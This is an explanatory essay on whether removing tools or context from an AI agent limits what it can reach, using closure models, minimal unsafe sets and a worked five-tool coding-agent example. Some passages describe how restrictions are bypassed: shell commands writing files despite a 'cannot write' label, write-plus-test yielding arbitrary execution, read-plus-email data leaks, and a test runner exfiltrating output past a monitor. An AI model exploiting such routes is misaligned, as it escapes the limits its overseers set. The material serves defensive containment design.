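# Does removing tools or context from an AI agent limit what it can do? The monotonicity argument and its assumptions

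## Configurations, outcomes and the claim that less access means less reach

A language-model agent is software in which a language model works through a task by calling other programs. The model itself only takes in and produces text. When an agent edits a file or sends a message, separate software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the action. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment, and the harness as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

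At each step, the harness puts together a text for the model, called the context, which contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant documents and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as "read the file settings.txt". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. According to Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the interface to its Claude models is stateless, so the model receives nothing from earlier turns unless the harness sends it again. Whoever controls the harness therefore decides what the model reads and which tools it has.

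*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. The definition rightly includes reading, since most leaks begin with a read. Many tools also need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that another system accepts as proof of permission. A credential does little to show what its holder ought to do with it. For example, an agent with a mailbox password can send any message the mailbox allows, whether or not anyone asked it to. The paper treats the security question as whether the right person has authorised the particular action within the scope of the task.

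A configuration is all the tools, context, credentials and rules that a harness gives a model for a task. An outcome is a state of the world, such as a repaired bug, an empty folder or a message in a stranger's inbox. An outcome is reachable if at least one sequence of available actions leads to it.

### A coding agent with five tools

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own source code. The harness offers the model five tools.

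| Tool | What the harness does when the model calls it |
|---|---|
| Read files | Returns the contents of a file on the machine |
| Write files | Creates a file or changes an existing one |
| Run tests | Runs the project's test suite and returns the results |
| Send email | Sends a message to any address |
| Shell | Runs any command the model writes, as if someone had typed it at a terminal |

The shell gives the harness less information about each action than the other four do. Anthropic explains that a general command tool gives the harness only a string, in the same form for every action, whereas a dedicated tool has typed arguments that the harness can inspect, block or log. For example, an email tool has a "recipient" field, while a shell command that sends an email has the address somewhere in a line of text.

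The machine holds a file of customer records, and the one outcome the company forbids is customer data leaving the company. In the glossary to their 1975 tutorial on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder call this problem confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. With all five tools, the coding agent is not confined, because it can read the customer file with one call and email it with another. So the company considers a smaller configuration with only the tools for reading files, writing files and running tests.

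### The claim and its uses

The claim is that if configuration B grants everything that configuration A does, then an agent can reach every outcome under B that it can reach under A. The argument is that any sequence of calls the agent could make under A, it could also make under B. In mathematical terms, the claim is that reach is monotone in the configuration, meaning that it never decreases as the configuration grows.

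Developers routinely assume that less access means less reach, usually without stating it. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building agents that start other agents, gives the example of a document reviewer that has only a file-reading tool and a text-search tool. The stated benefit is that the reviewer can analyse documentation but never accidentally modify it. People can believe this from the tool list alone, without testing the reviewer on a thousand documents.

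If the claim holds, showing that the forbidden outcome is out of reach under a large configuration also shows this for every smaller configuration contained in it, including those that nobody has thought of yet. This matters in practice because the number of configurations grows quickly with the number of tools. Five tools make 32 possible sets, counting the empty one, and a company could check them all in an afternoon. But *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of how to contain systems whose connections change while they run, counted 43 tools visible to one agent at the start of its session, which make about 8.8 trillion sets.

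If a configuration is safe, we can infer that its subsets are safe, and if it is dangerous, we can infer that its supersets are dangerous. The reverse inferences don't hold. The coding agent can leak customer data with all five tools, but this doesn't show whether it can with only three. The company has to examine the three-tool configuration separately. If that configuration passes, the company can infer, without further examination, that the seven smaller tool sets within it are also safe.

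The principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, depends on something close to the monotonicity claim. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or an error. If removing a privilege could make new harmful outcomes possible, holding fewer privileges would not in itself be a protection. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to present-day coding agents and finds the default reversed, because an installed agent routinely inherits file access, credentials and network access wholesale.

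*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) turns the principle into a filter on what the model sees. Each tool in the library has a description, the conditions it needs, the effects it produces, a cost and a risk level. A tool with irreversible or externally visible effects, such as sending or deleting, also has a list of authorisations that must be present before the harness may show the tool to the model. At each step the filter selects which tools are visible, and the agent picks its next call only from those. In the coding example, the email tool would stay hidden until the required authorisation, such as a manager's approval, was on record.

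### Delegation and the subset rule

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, and this is where the claim is relied on most. The coding agent, for example, might start a sub-agent to check the documentation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for passing tasks between agents and people, requires the delegating agent to grant permission for only the strict subset of resources that the sub-task needs, never its full authority. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions attenuation. The paper's reason for requiring it is that if an attacker takes over an agent at the edge of the network, the damage should not spread to the whole network.

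Two agent architectures from 2026 write the rule as mathematics. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, represents each link in a delegation chain by a set of capabilities $K_i$, where a capability consists of a resource, an operation on it, a set of constraints and an expiry time. Every delegation must satisfy

$$K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$$

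and the authority in force at the end of the chain is the intersection of all the sets along it. Take a developer who holds all five tools, a coding agent with reading, writing and testing, and a documentation checker with reading only. The intersection is reading. An attacker who captures the checker therefore gets the right to read and no more. Tallam's system enforces the rule at the moment of delegation, and it rejects a policy that would give a child more than its parent as malformed, so that no combination of policies can add up to an expansion.

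Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, split the same condition into four parts. The child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's, and so must its scope, which is the data and resources those permissions cover. Its budget may not exceed what the parent has left, and if the parent has several children at once, their combined budgets must fit within that amount. Its authority may not outlast the parent's. Sharma and Shah stress that the subset relation depends on meaning, since "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records" even though neither phrase contains the other. Someone therefore has to define how scopes compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, has the same problem and leaves the general ordering to each domain. Sharma and Shah also allow a sub-agent that needs more than its parent holds to get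 it, but only through a new grant from an independent authority.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) comes closest to addressing the coding company's worry, because its grants list destinations as well as operations. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts is allowed to send results to the user or to internal systems. When that agent tries to create a helper that can also send data to an external web address, the system refuses before the helper does anything.

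All of these rules constrain declared authority, which is what the grant permits on paper. They leave open the monotonicity claim that a smaller grant also means a smaller set of outcomes. Tallam's architecture governs delegated action, not model behaviour, and Tallam argues for its guarantees from its structure without proving them formally. Tallam also warns that a sequence of individually permitted actions can together cause a leak.

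Not every harness imposes the subset rule. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can connect a sub-agent to tool servers that the main conversation does not have, although restrictions set by the organisation still apply. The same documentation gives an example called "safe-researcher", a sub-agent with "restricted capabilities" whose tools are two kinds of file search, a file reader and a shell. The accompanying text says it cannot write files. It has no dedicated tool for writing them, but shell commands can do so. *Reachability, Not Observation* measured this gap in its own inventory of tools and found that five of ten types of effect remained reachable through the shell after the tools named for each type were removed.

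### Three meanings of "can"

The claim says what an agent "can" reach, and people use that word in at least three ways.

On the reachability reading, an agent can bring about an outcome if some sequence of available actions leads to it, however unlikely any model is to find that sequence. The best-policy reading concerns how likely the outcome is when the agent follows the policy most likely to bring it about. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, based on what the agent has observed so far. The behavioural reading concerns what the installed model, as trained, does when someone runs it.

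An encrypted file shows how the three differ. Suppose the customer records are encrypted with a random passphrase, one of a trillion equally likely ones. Configuration B includes the passphrase in the context, and configuration A is identical except that it lacks that line. Under both, some sequence of actions decrypts the file and emails it, because the model can type the correct passphrase whether or not it is in the context. Removing the line therefore changes nothing on the reachability reading. It matters a great deal on the best-policy reading, because an ideal policy succeeds every time under B, while its first guess under A has one chance in a trillion of being right. Only trials can show how the installed model would behave. It might never open the file under either configuration, or it might mail the records to the wrong person by accident under B.

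Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* makes a related distinction. It separates a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its absolute capabilities and propensities, and separates all three from the behaviour it actually produces. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the same notion of affordances and describes permissions as a way to narrow what each affordance makes possible. A tool is an affordance in this sense, so removing one most directly affects what the system has the opportunity to do. Evaluators often use "capability" in a different sense. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Capability in this sense depends on the model's skill but not its willingness, so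 it falls between the best policy and observed behaviour.

The evidence needed depends on which reading of the claim is used. A structural bound is a limit derived from what the tools can do, whatever the model chooses, while a tested bound is inferred from how a particular model behaved in trials. A tested bound is less reliable when applied to a different configuration, because measured performance sometimes rises when developers remove tools. Apollo Research recommends an audit of any proposal to change a system's affordances. Someone who trusts the monotonicity claim might want to exempt proposals that only remove affordances. That exemption would be reasonable if it relied on a structural bound whose premises hold, but hard to defend if it relied on a tested bound.

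In its simplest form the argument takes four things for granted:

1. The tool list is complete, in that it names every tool the agent can call and everything each of those tools can do.
2. The agent affects the world only through the listed tools, and receives information only through them and the context that the harness supplies.
3. The model is the same under both configurations.
4. The environment is deterministic and does not react, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and no person or program responds differently because the agent has fewer tools.

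## Ordering the configurations and proving the bound

To prove that a smaller configuration reaches no more than a larger one, we need to define "smaller" exactly. We write a configuration as a pair $c = (T, K)$, where $T$ is the set of tool calls that the harness will carry out if the model asks for them, and $K$ is the set of texts that the harness puts in the context.

Credentials and rules belong in $T$ when software applies them, because they determine which calls go through. A mailbox password adds calls to $T$, and a filter that blocks outside addresses removes some. A rule that exists only as a sentence in the instructions belongs in $K$. Adding "never email customer data" to the instructions therefore makes the configuration larger and leaves every email call in $T$.

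### The inclusion order

One configuration is below another if the second grants everything that the first does:

$$(T, K) \le (T', K') \quad\text{means}\quad T \subseteq T' \ \text{ and } \ K \subseteq K'$$

Defining $T$ by calls rather than tool names solves the problem of comparing scopes, at least in principle. In Sharma and Shah's example, permission to read one customer case is below permission to read all the records because it allows only some of the same calls.

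*Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chain of configurations ordered in this way for agents that operate power grids and cooling systems. At the lowest level, the agent has only the task prompt. Each higher level keeps everything from the level below and adds more: first manuals and specifications, then sensor readings and logs, then the layout and governing equations of the physical system, and finally a simulator on which the agent can try out actions. Lin and colleagues warn that performance does not necessarily improve along the chain, because extra material can distract the agent or lead it to take needless actions.

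Most pairs of configurations can't be ordered this way. Reading plus email is neither above nor below writing plus testing. If a developer replaces the shell with a web browser, the old and new configurations are also incomparable, even if the browser looks milder. The monotonicity claim doesn't apply to such a swap, so someone has to examine the new configuration from scratch.

Security designers use richer versions of the same order. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, compare grants of authority on five fields: the goal, the phase of the task, the resources, the permitted types of effect and the expiry time. One grant is smaller than another only if it is no larger on any of the five. Tallam uses plain inclusion for delegation chains. Its advantage is that a program can check, before the agents run, whether a chain could ever confer a capability that one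 of its links lacks.

### Replaying a run

A run under $c$ is a finite sequence of tool calls $a_1, \dots, a_n$, all in $T$, that begins in some state $s_0$. The state of the world after the $i$th call is $s_i$. $\mathrm{Reach}(c)$ is the set of states in which a run under $c$ can end. It includes $s_0$, since a run may contain no calls. Zhang and Zhang define effective authority in almost the same way, as every effect that some finite sequence of permitted actions produces.

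The bound is

$$c \le c' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Reach}(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}(c')$$

To prove the bound, we take any outcome in $\mathrm{Reach}(c)$ and a run $a_1, \dots, a_n$ under $c$ that ends there. We then make the same calls in the same order under $c'$, from the same starting state. If both worlds are in state $s_{i-1}$ after $i-1$ calls, the next call also leaves them in the same state, provided that four premises hold.

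| Step in the proof | Premise | A case in which the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Call $a_i$ is in $T$, so it is in $T'$, and the harness carries it out under $c'$ too | The same call exists | The harness hides the file reader whenever the agent has a shell |
| In state $s_{i-1}$, the call does the same thing under $c'$ as under $c$ | The call has the same effect | Under $c'$ the test runner also reports its results to a remote server |
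| The state stays put until the next call | Nothing else changes the state | The larger configuration comes with a background program that overwrites files |
| Any person or service that responds to the call responds in the same way | The surroundings answer alike | A manager approves file changes for an agent without email and refuses them for an agent with it |

Both worlds are then in state $s_i$. Repeating this step for each call brings the run under $c'$ to the same final state, so the outcome is also in $\mathrm{Reach}(c')$, which completes the proof.

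The extra tools in $c'$ are never used, so the proof doesn't depend on what they can do. It assumes only that their presence doesn't affect the other calls, so the result also covers configurations that nobody has analysed.

The test-runner case comes from Zhang and Zhang, who use it to show how a security monitor can be fooled. A harness loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. When the agent runs the tests, which it has permission to do, the output goes to an outside server. The monitor receives a request for a local test and allows it every time. How much this weakens the replay proof depends on the outcome. An additional transmission can't undo "the customer data has left the company", but it does prevent "the tests have passed and nothing has left the machine". The proof is strongest for outcomes that stay true once they have happened, which include most of the outcomes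 that companies forbid.

The argument still holds if each call under $c$ can be replaced by a series of calls under $c'$ with the same effect. Computer scientists then say that the system under $c'$ simulates the one under $c$. For example, an agent with only a shell can match a call to the file reader by running a command that prints the file. It can therefore reach at least as much as an agent with only the file reader, although neither configuration includes the other.

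The bound also permits equality. Removing a tool never expands what the agent can reach, and may leave it unchanged.

Conflict analysis uses the same step. Kato (2026), in *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, studies disputes in which each party can move the conflict from one state to another, and a party with more moves can reach at least as many states. Kato also proves that if a party's opponents gain moves, the set of states that the party has no reason to leave can grow but not shrink, because the opponents have more ways to punish it for leaving. The party may therefore move less when its opponents can do more.

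### Where the model comes in

The proof does not refer to a language model, because $\mathrm{Reach}(c)$ counts every sequence of calls that the harness would carry out and so is the same whichever model the developer installs. For the same reason, removing a document from $K$ leaves $\mathrm{Reach}$ unchanged, as removing the passphrase did in the encrypted-file example.

The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds, matter only if we restrict attention to runs that a given model would produce. Let $\mathrm{Reach}_M(c)$ be the outcomes that model $M$ brings about under $c$ with a probability above some threshold, say one in a million. (Some threshold is necessary, because models usually choose their words partly at random and almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing.) For every model we have

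$$\mathrm{Reach}_M(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}(c')$$

But we cannot conclude that $\mathrm{Reach}_M(c) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}_M(c')$. The replay works only if $M$ makes the same calls under $c'$, and it may not, because its input now includes more tool descriptions and perhaps more documents. Suppose that a model with only a file reader looks for a bug by opening every file in turn, including the customer records. Given a shell as well, it searches the source code with one command and never opens the records. The model then opens the records under the smaller configuration but not under the larger one, even though its weights are the same.

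If the developer also changes the model between the two configurations, a comparison of behaviour mixes the effects of both changes. Keeping the weights fixed removes the effect of changing the model, but it doesn't make behaviour monotone.

The bound on $\mathrm{Reach}$ avoids all this because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or knowledge. Zhang and Zhang's main theorem doesn't either. They prove that every protected effect stays within limits set by the user, even if the model, its instructions, its memory and any code it generates are all under an attacker's control. Their conditions concern the monitor. Every protected effect must pass through it, and it must never underestimate what the agent can do. It must apply its admission rules correctly, attribute each action to a single grant and be out of the agent's reach, and no sub-agent may receive more than its parent. A developer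 could replace the model without violating any of these conditions, although Zhang and Zhang would let the user's grant lapse if it had not allowed for such a change.

### A model that a computer can check

The replay proof ranks configurations but doesn't show that the largest one is safe, and every inference about the smaller ones starts from that claim. Computing $\mathrm{Reach}$ exactly is impossible in general. As Zhang and Zhang point out, an agent with a shell can run any program, so deciding what it can reach would mean solving the halting problem, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops. They recommend computing a larger set that is certain to contain everything reachable. If the forbidden outcome is outside that set, it is outside $\mathrm{Reach}$ too.

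Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a model simple enough for this. It has a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of the form "these capabilities together yield that one". A capability can be a tool, a skill, a piece of access or an outcome. The closure of a starting set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything that can be reached from $A$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears.

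The algorithm follows the definition. Begin with $C_0 = A$. In each round, find the rules whose preconditions are all in the current set and add whatever they yield:

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{\, v : \text{some rule } S \to v \text{ has } S \subseteq C_i \,\}$$

The process stops when a round adds nothing, and it must eventually stop because every earlier round adds at least one capability. Spera also gives a faster version, in which each rule has a counter of its unmet preconditions. When a capability is added, the program lowers the counter of each rule that requires it, and a rule takes effect when its counter reaches zero. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules of at most $k$ preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to $n + mk$, which is fast even for a long list of rules.

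A closure can be much larger than its starting set. In Spera's illustration, a travel assistant starts with two of twelve capabilities: understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding a request yields flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile lookup together yield price comparison, which leads to bookings. After five rounds the assistant has all twelve capabilities, including selling travel insurance.

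Closure is monotone, and the proof is the replay argument with rules in place of calls. Suppose $A \subseteq B$, and run the algorithm on both. The set grown from $A$ starts inside the set grown from $B$. If it is still inside after some round, then any rule that applies to the smaller set also applies to the larger one, which contains all the same preconditions, so the containment holds after the next round too. Hence $\mathrm{cl}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(B)$. The argument works because every rule requires only that things be present, and a single rule of the form "if there is no monitor, then …" would break it.

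The model also assumes that capabilities persist, so an agent never uses one up. Network security analysts make the same assumption when they draw attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) describes it as the principle that an attacker never gives up a privilege once obtained, and calls it reasonable in most cases, though not all. The assumption keeps the graphs small because paths that differ only in the order of their steps merge into one.

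An agent with a single-use access code or a spending limit violates the assumption. The closure may then include an outcome that the agent would run out of money before reaching, but it won't omit one that the agent can reach, so the error is on the cautious side. A missing rule is much worse, because it can make the closure too small and an unsafe configuration look safe.

Rules with several preconditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in the benchmark where a program inferred the dependencies and 36.5% in the one that came with its own labels. These are ordinary tasks, so the figures don't measure how many combinations are dangerous. They do suggest that reviewing tools one at a time will miss much of what the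 tools do together.

In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proves that the model is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, an established language for querying databases, so a company can apply it with existing software. A rule becomes a statement such as "if the agent has read and has email, then it has leak", and the closure is everything that the program derives. When a rule changes, known methods from database research can update the closure without recomputing it from scratch.

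### Safe sets and the edge of safety

Let $F$ be a set of forbidden capabilities, such as the leak. A configuration $A$ is safe if $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$. If $A$ is safe and $B \subseteq A$, then $\mathrm{cl}(B) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(A)$, so $B$ is safe too. The coding company wants to make this inference when it approves a configuration and all its subsets together.

The safe configurations therefore form a connected region at the bottom of the order, and the unsafe ones lie above it. Spera describes the boundary by its minimal unsafe sets. Each reaches something forbidden, but removing any one member stops it from doing so. Every unsafe configuration contains at least one minimal unsafe set, which we can find by removing members one at a time for as long as the set stays unsafe. Given a complete list of these sets, we can judge any configuration by checking whether it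 contains one of them.

A set belongs on the list of minimal unsafe sets if its closure contains something forbidden, but the closure no longer does when any one member is left out. Checking a set of three capabilities therefore takes four closure computations. Because this procedure is fast, Spera's statement that the check is coNP-complete can't be right unless P equals NP. coNP-complete problems have no known fast solution. Producing the whole list can still be slow, since it may contain an enormous number of sets.

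### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, but the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Spera proves the latter with three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and one rule: $u_1$ and $u_2$ together yield $f$. Neither $\{u_1\}$ nor $\{u_2\}$ triggers the rule alone, so each set is its own closure and is safe. Their union meets both preconditions, so its closure is $\{u_1, u_2, f\}$, and the union is unsafe.

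This could not happen if every rule had only one precondition, because anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from one of the parts. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how privileges can be gained by combination, and presents the contribution as an exact treatment for AI agents.

The result matters for delegation. Suppose the coding agent starts two sub-agents, one that can only read files and one that can only send email. Each is safe by itself and holds a strict subset of its parent's tools, so a harness that enforces the subset rule allows both. But if the reader can pass text to the sender, the pair can leak the customer records. When agents share information, the harness should therefore check whether their combined tools contain a minimal unsafe set.

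Larger minimal unsafe sets can be split into more pairs of safe sets whose union is unsafe. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which applies Spera's framework to customer-service dialogues, calculates that a forbidden outcome that needs $k$ capabilities together creates at least $2^{k-1} - 1$ such pairs. For three capabilities, the bound is three pairs, one for each way of separating a single capability from the other two.

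The three-capability example also refutes one of Spera's own theorems. Spera claims that closure has diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that a new capability adds no more to the closure of a large set than to that of a smaller set inside it. In the example, $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ each have a closure of size 1, but together they have one of size 3. Adding $u_2$ to the empty set therefore increases the size of the closure by one, while adding it to $\{u_1\}$ increases it by two.

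Spera's proof cites a general result that the size of a closure has diminishing returns in every finite system of this kind, but the example shows that this is false. *Safety as Computation* repeats the claim. Spera also uses it to derive a guarantee that adding capabilities greedily, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. That guarantee fails too. The error would also mislead anyone deciding which tools to grant, because it suggests that the tenth tool matters less than the second, when the tenth may complete a dangerous combination. Monotonicity and the results about safe subsets don't depend on the claim, so they still hold.

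### The five tools worked through

We can now determine which sets of the coding company's tools allow customer data to leak. Three rules describe how these tools combine.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read + email → leak | The agent reads the customer file and mails its contents |
| Shell → read, write, test | Shell commands can print files, create files and start the test suite |
| Write + test → shell | The agent writes a test file containing any commands it likes, and the test runner executes them |

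In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call what the first rule describes "permission laundering". For example, an agent can read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outside address while passing every separate permission check. The second rule agrees with the inventory in *Reachability, Not Observation*, where a shell could do what many of the removed tools did. The third rule is easy to overlook because neither writing a file nor running the tests sounds like running arbitrary commands.

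The example also assumes that the company has blocked all outgoing connections except the email tool's, so a shell command can't send anything out of the machine.

Take an agent with writing, testing and email. It has neither a file reader nor a shell, so it looks harmless at first. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with write, test and email.
2. Write and test yield the shell.
3. The shell yields read.
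4. Read and email yield the leak.

To find all the minimal unsafe sets, work backwards from the leak. The leak needs read and email. No rule yields email, so every unsafe set contains the email tool itself. Read is either in the set or comes from the shell, and the shell is either in the set or comes from write and test. This leaves three minimal unsafe sets:

- {read, email}
- {shell, email}
- {write, test, email}

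Of the 32 configurations, the 16 without email are all safe. A safe configuration with email can't contain read or shell, and it can't contain both write and test. That leaves email alone, email with write, and email with test. So 19 configurations are safe and 13 are unsafe.

The smaller configuration that the company considered, {read, write, test}, is among the 19, but its closure contains the shell. The sets {shell}, {write, test}, {read, write, test} and {read, write, test, shell} all have the same closure. When the company dropped the shell and the email tool, all its protection against the leak came from dropping email, because the agent could still use write and test to do anything the shell allowed.

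This makes the verdict fragile. Suppose the block on outgoing connections has a hole. We then need a fourth rule, under which the shell yields email. The minimal unsafe sets become {shell}, {write, test} and {read, email}. Only 9 of the 32 configurations are then safe, and the company's three-tool configuration is no longer one of them. Closure is still monotone with the fourth rule, so the company's reasoning would have been correct but its list of rules incomplete.

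The company could also keep both read and email, and change what happens when the agent combines them. Jiang and colleagues do this by attaching a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations on all of their lists, so a summary of the customer file inherits the file's restrictions. In the model, this removes the rule "read + email → leak" and leaves the tool set unchanged. The protection covers only data movements that their software can detect, and it relies on accurate descriptions of the tools.

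Whether a model includes the leak depends on how we define its outcomes. Zhang and Zhang caution that their theorem bounds separate effects and does not track the flow of information. In their framework, reading a secret and sending a message are separate effects, so the user's limits can allow both even when the message reveals the secret. The five-tool example includes the leak only because we listed it as a capability with its own rule.

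### Six checks for 32 configurations

Suppose the company had no list of rules and had to pay a security expert to examine configurations one by one. Monotonicity means the expert can skip most of them, because every subset of a safe configuration is safe and every superset of an unsafe one is unsafe. If the configurations to examine are chosen well, six examinations are enough to classify them all.

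| Configuration examined | What the closure adds | Verdict | Configurations newly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, write, test, shell | Nothing | Safe | 16 |
| Read, email | Leak | Unsafe | 8 |
| Shell, email | Read, write, test, leak | Unsafe | 4 |
| Write, test, email | Shell, read, leak | Unsafe | 1 |
| Write, email | Nothing | Safe | 2 |
| Test, email | Nothing | Safe | 1 |

The six are the three minimal unsafe sets and the three maximal safe sets, meaning safe sets that would become unsafe if the company added any other tool. Kurz (2014), in *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions*, proves that examining these two groups is always enough and that none of their members can be skipped. If the expert has examined every set except {write, test, email}, all its proper subsets are safe and all its proper supersets are unsafe. The set itself could still be either safe or unsafe,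 so the expert can't infer the answer from the other sets.

Someone who doesn't know the boundary in advance will usually need more than six examinations to find it. Kurz discusses an algorithm by Gainanov that finds minimal unsafe sets one at a time, with at most $n+1$ examinations for each when there are $n$ tools. To find one, it starts from an unsafe configuration and tries removing each tool once, putting the tool back if its removal makes the configuration safe. Starting with all five tools, the configuration stays unsafe as read, write and test are removed in turn. Removing either email or the shell would then make it safe, so both stay, and the minimal unsafe set is {shell, email}.

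In the worst case, the expert has to examine 20 configurations of five tools. This happens, for example, if any three tools together cause harm and no two do, because the expert then has to examine all ten pairs and all ten triples. Without monotonicity, the expert would always have to examine all 32 configurations, since no verdict would imply any other. There are about 4.3 billion ways to label 32 configurations safe or unsafe, but only 7,581 of them are monotone, according to the counts Kurz lists.

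In the worst case, the number of minimal unsafe sets grows quickly with the number of tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* counted 43 tools in a single agent's session, which could produce about a trillion such sets. A company that has written down its rules can avoid this problem by computing one closure, for the largest configuration it intends to use, because if that configuration is safe, so is every configuration below it in the ordering.

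One examination can replace many if the expert works out what the tools make possible and the four premises of the replay proof hold. Trial runs of the agent give only a tested bound, so a clean result with four tools doesn't guarantee one with three.

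## Finding rules that depend on something being absent

The usual four premises leave out a fifth, which is that nothing becomes possible because something else is missing. The replay proof relies on this premise because it needs the harness to carry out every call under the larger configuration that it carries out under the smaller one. Closure relies on it because its rules can only require capabilities to be present.

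Suppose the coding company's harness adds the email tool to any configuration that lacks the test tool, so that the agent can ask a colleague to run the tests. The company has approved a configuration with the read, write and test tools, which can't leak customer data. A developer then removes the test tool as an extra precaution. The harness adds the email tool, and the agent can now read the customer file and email it to anyone.

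The fallback makes six of the 19 safe configurations unsafe: {read}, {shell}, {read, write}, {read, shell}, {write, shell} and {read, write, shell}. All six are subsets of {read, write, test, shell}, which is still safe. An expert who examined only that configuration and approved all 16 of its subsets would be wrong about six.

Designers of access-control systems met the same problem with information missing from users' requests. A request carries attributes, such as the user's role or a certificate, and the system grants or refuses it according to a policy. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) calls a policy monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the user. Without this property, a user can gain access by leaving something out, which researchers call an attribute-hiding attack. *Automated Certification of Authorisation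 Policy Resistance* (2013) also lists non-hostile reasons for missing information, including transmission errors, expired certificates, concern for privacy and users who don't know that they should disclose something.

An email filter that blocks attachments labelled "confidential" has this weakness, because it lets through any file that has lost its label. The company could instead allow only attachments labelled "cleared for release", so that a missing label blocks the message. *PTaCL* (2011) describes another repair, in a language for writing access policies. When information is missing, a policy can return several possible decisions, and the system grants the request only if all of them are "allow". The paper proves that, for policies built in certain ways, any request the system allows with information missing would also have been allowed with the full information.

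### Fallbacks, prohibitions and backups

Fallbacks are often hard to notice because they look like ordinary error handling. For example, a harness might let the agent download pages through the shell when the web-search tool is unavailable. Default settings can also expand access when something is removed. If a program treats an empty list of permitted addresses as "no restriction", deleting the last address lets the agent connect to any address.

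Comparing configurations by their lists of components can mislead when a component is a prohibition. Many harnesses support hooks, small programs that run before a tool call and can refuse it. If a configuration has five tools and a hook that refuses email to outside addresses, deleting the hook shortens the list of components but lets more calls through. The inclusion order ranks the two configurations correctly because it compares calls, but someone who compares the settings files would rank them backwards. Deleting a prohibition that exists only as a written instruction doesn't let more calls through, because the instruction never blocked any.

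Removing a backup can break the bound if the agent doesn't control the backup. Suppose a separate service copies the source code every hour and the agent can't touch the copies. The agent can't reach a state in which no copy of the code exists unless the company turns the service off. An undo tool that the agent itself calls doesn't give the same protection. The agent can delete the files and never call the tool, so it can reach the state in which the files are gone with or without it.

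Removing the undo tool can still seem to create a new outcome if the company forbids "permanent loss" and defines it as loss that no available tool call can reverse. That definition depends on which tools the agent has, so removing the undo tool reclassifies the same deleted file from a temporary loss to a permanent one. Comparing configurations works only if the forbidden outcome is defined as a state of the world, without reference to the agent's tools.

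A developer can find many of these cases by removing one component at a time and listing the calls the harness would then carry out. Any call that appears only after a component is removed depends on that component being absent. This test misses fallbacks that run only when two tools are missing at once, so the developer also has to read the harness code for conditions such as "if unavailable", "unless" and "otherwise".

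### Giving each component a sign

The order can be repaired by giving each component a sign. A component is positive if adding it can only add calls, as a tool or a credential normally does. It is negative if adding it can only remove them, as a hook that refuses calls does. Write a configuration's positive components as $P$ and its negative ones as $N$, and define

$$(P, N) \le (P', N') \quad\text{means}\quad P \subseteq P' \ \text{ and } \ N \supseteq N'$$

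Deleting a prohibition now makes the configuration larger. A call goes through exactly when something in $P$ provides it and nothing in $N$ blocks it. In the larger configuration, $P'$ provides every call that $P$ does and $N'$ blocks only calls that $N$ blocks, so every call that went through before still does. The replay proof then applies if its other premises hold.

Signs have to be consistent across a whole set of rules. *Order-consistent programs are cautiously monotonic*, a work on logic programming, tests for this with a method it credits to Kunen (1989). A set of rules passes if all the facts can be divided into two groups so that, for every rule, the facts it requires to be present are in the same group as its conclusion and the facts it requires to be absent are in the other group.

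Suppose that read and email together cause a leak if no filter is running, and that the filter runs unless an administrator has set an override. Read, email and leak must then be in one group and the filter in the other. The override must be in the opposite group from the filter, so it is in the same group as the leak. This makes it a positive component, even though an administrator might list it among the security settings.

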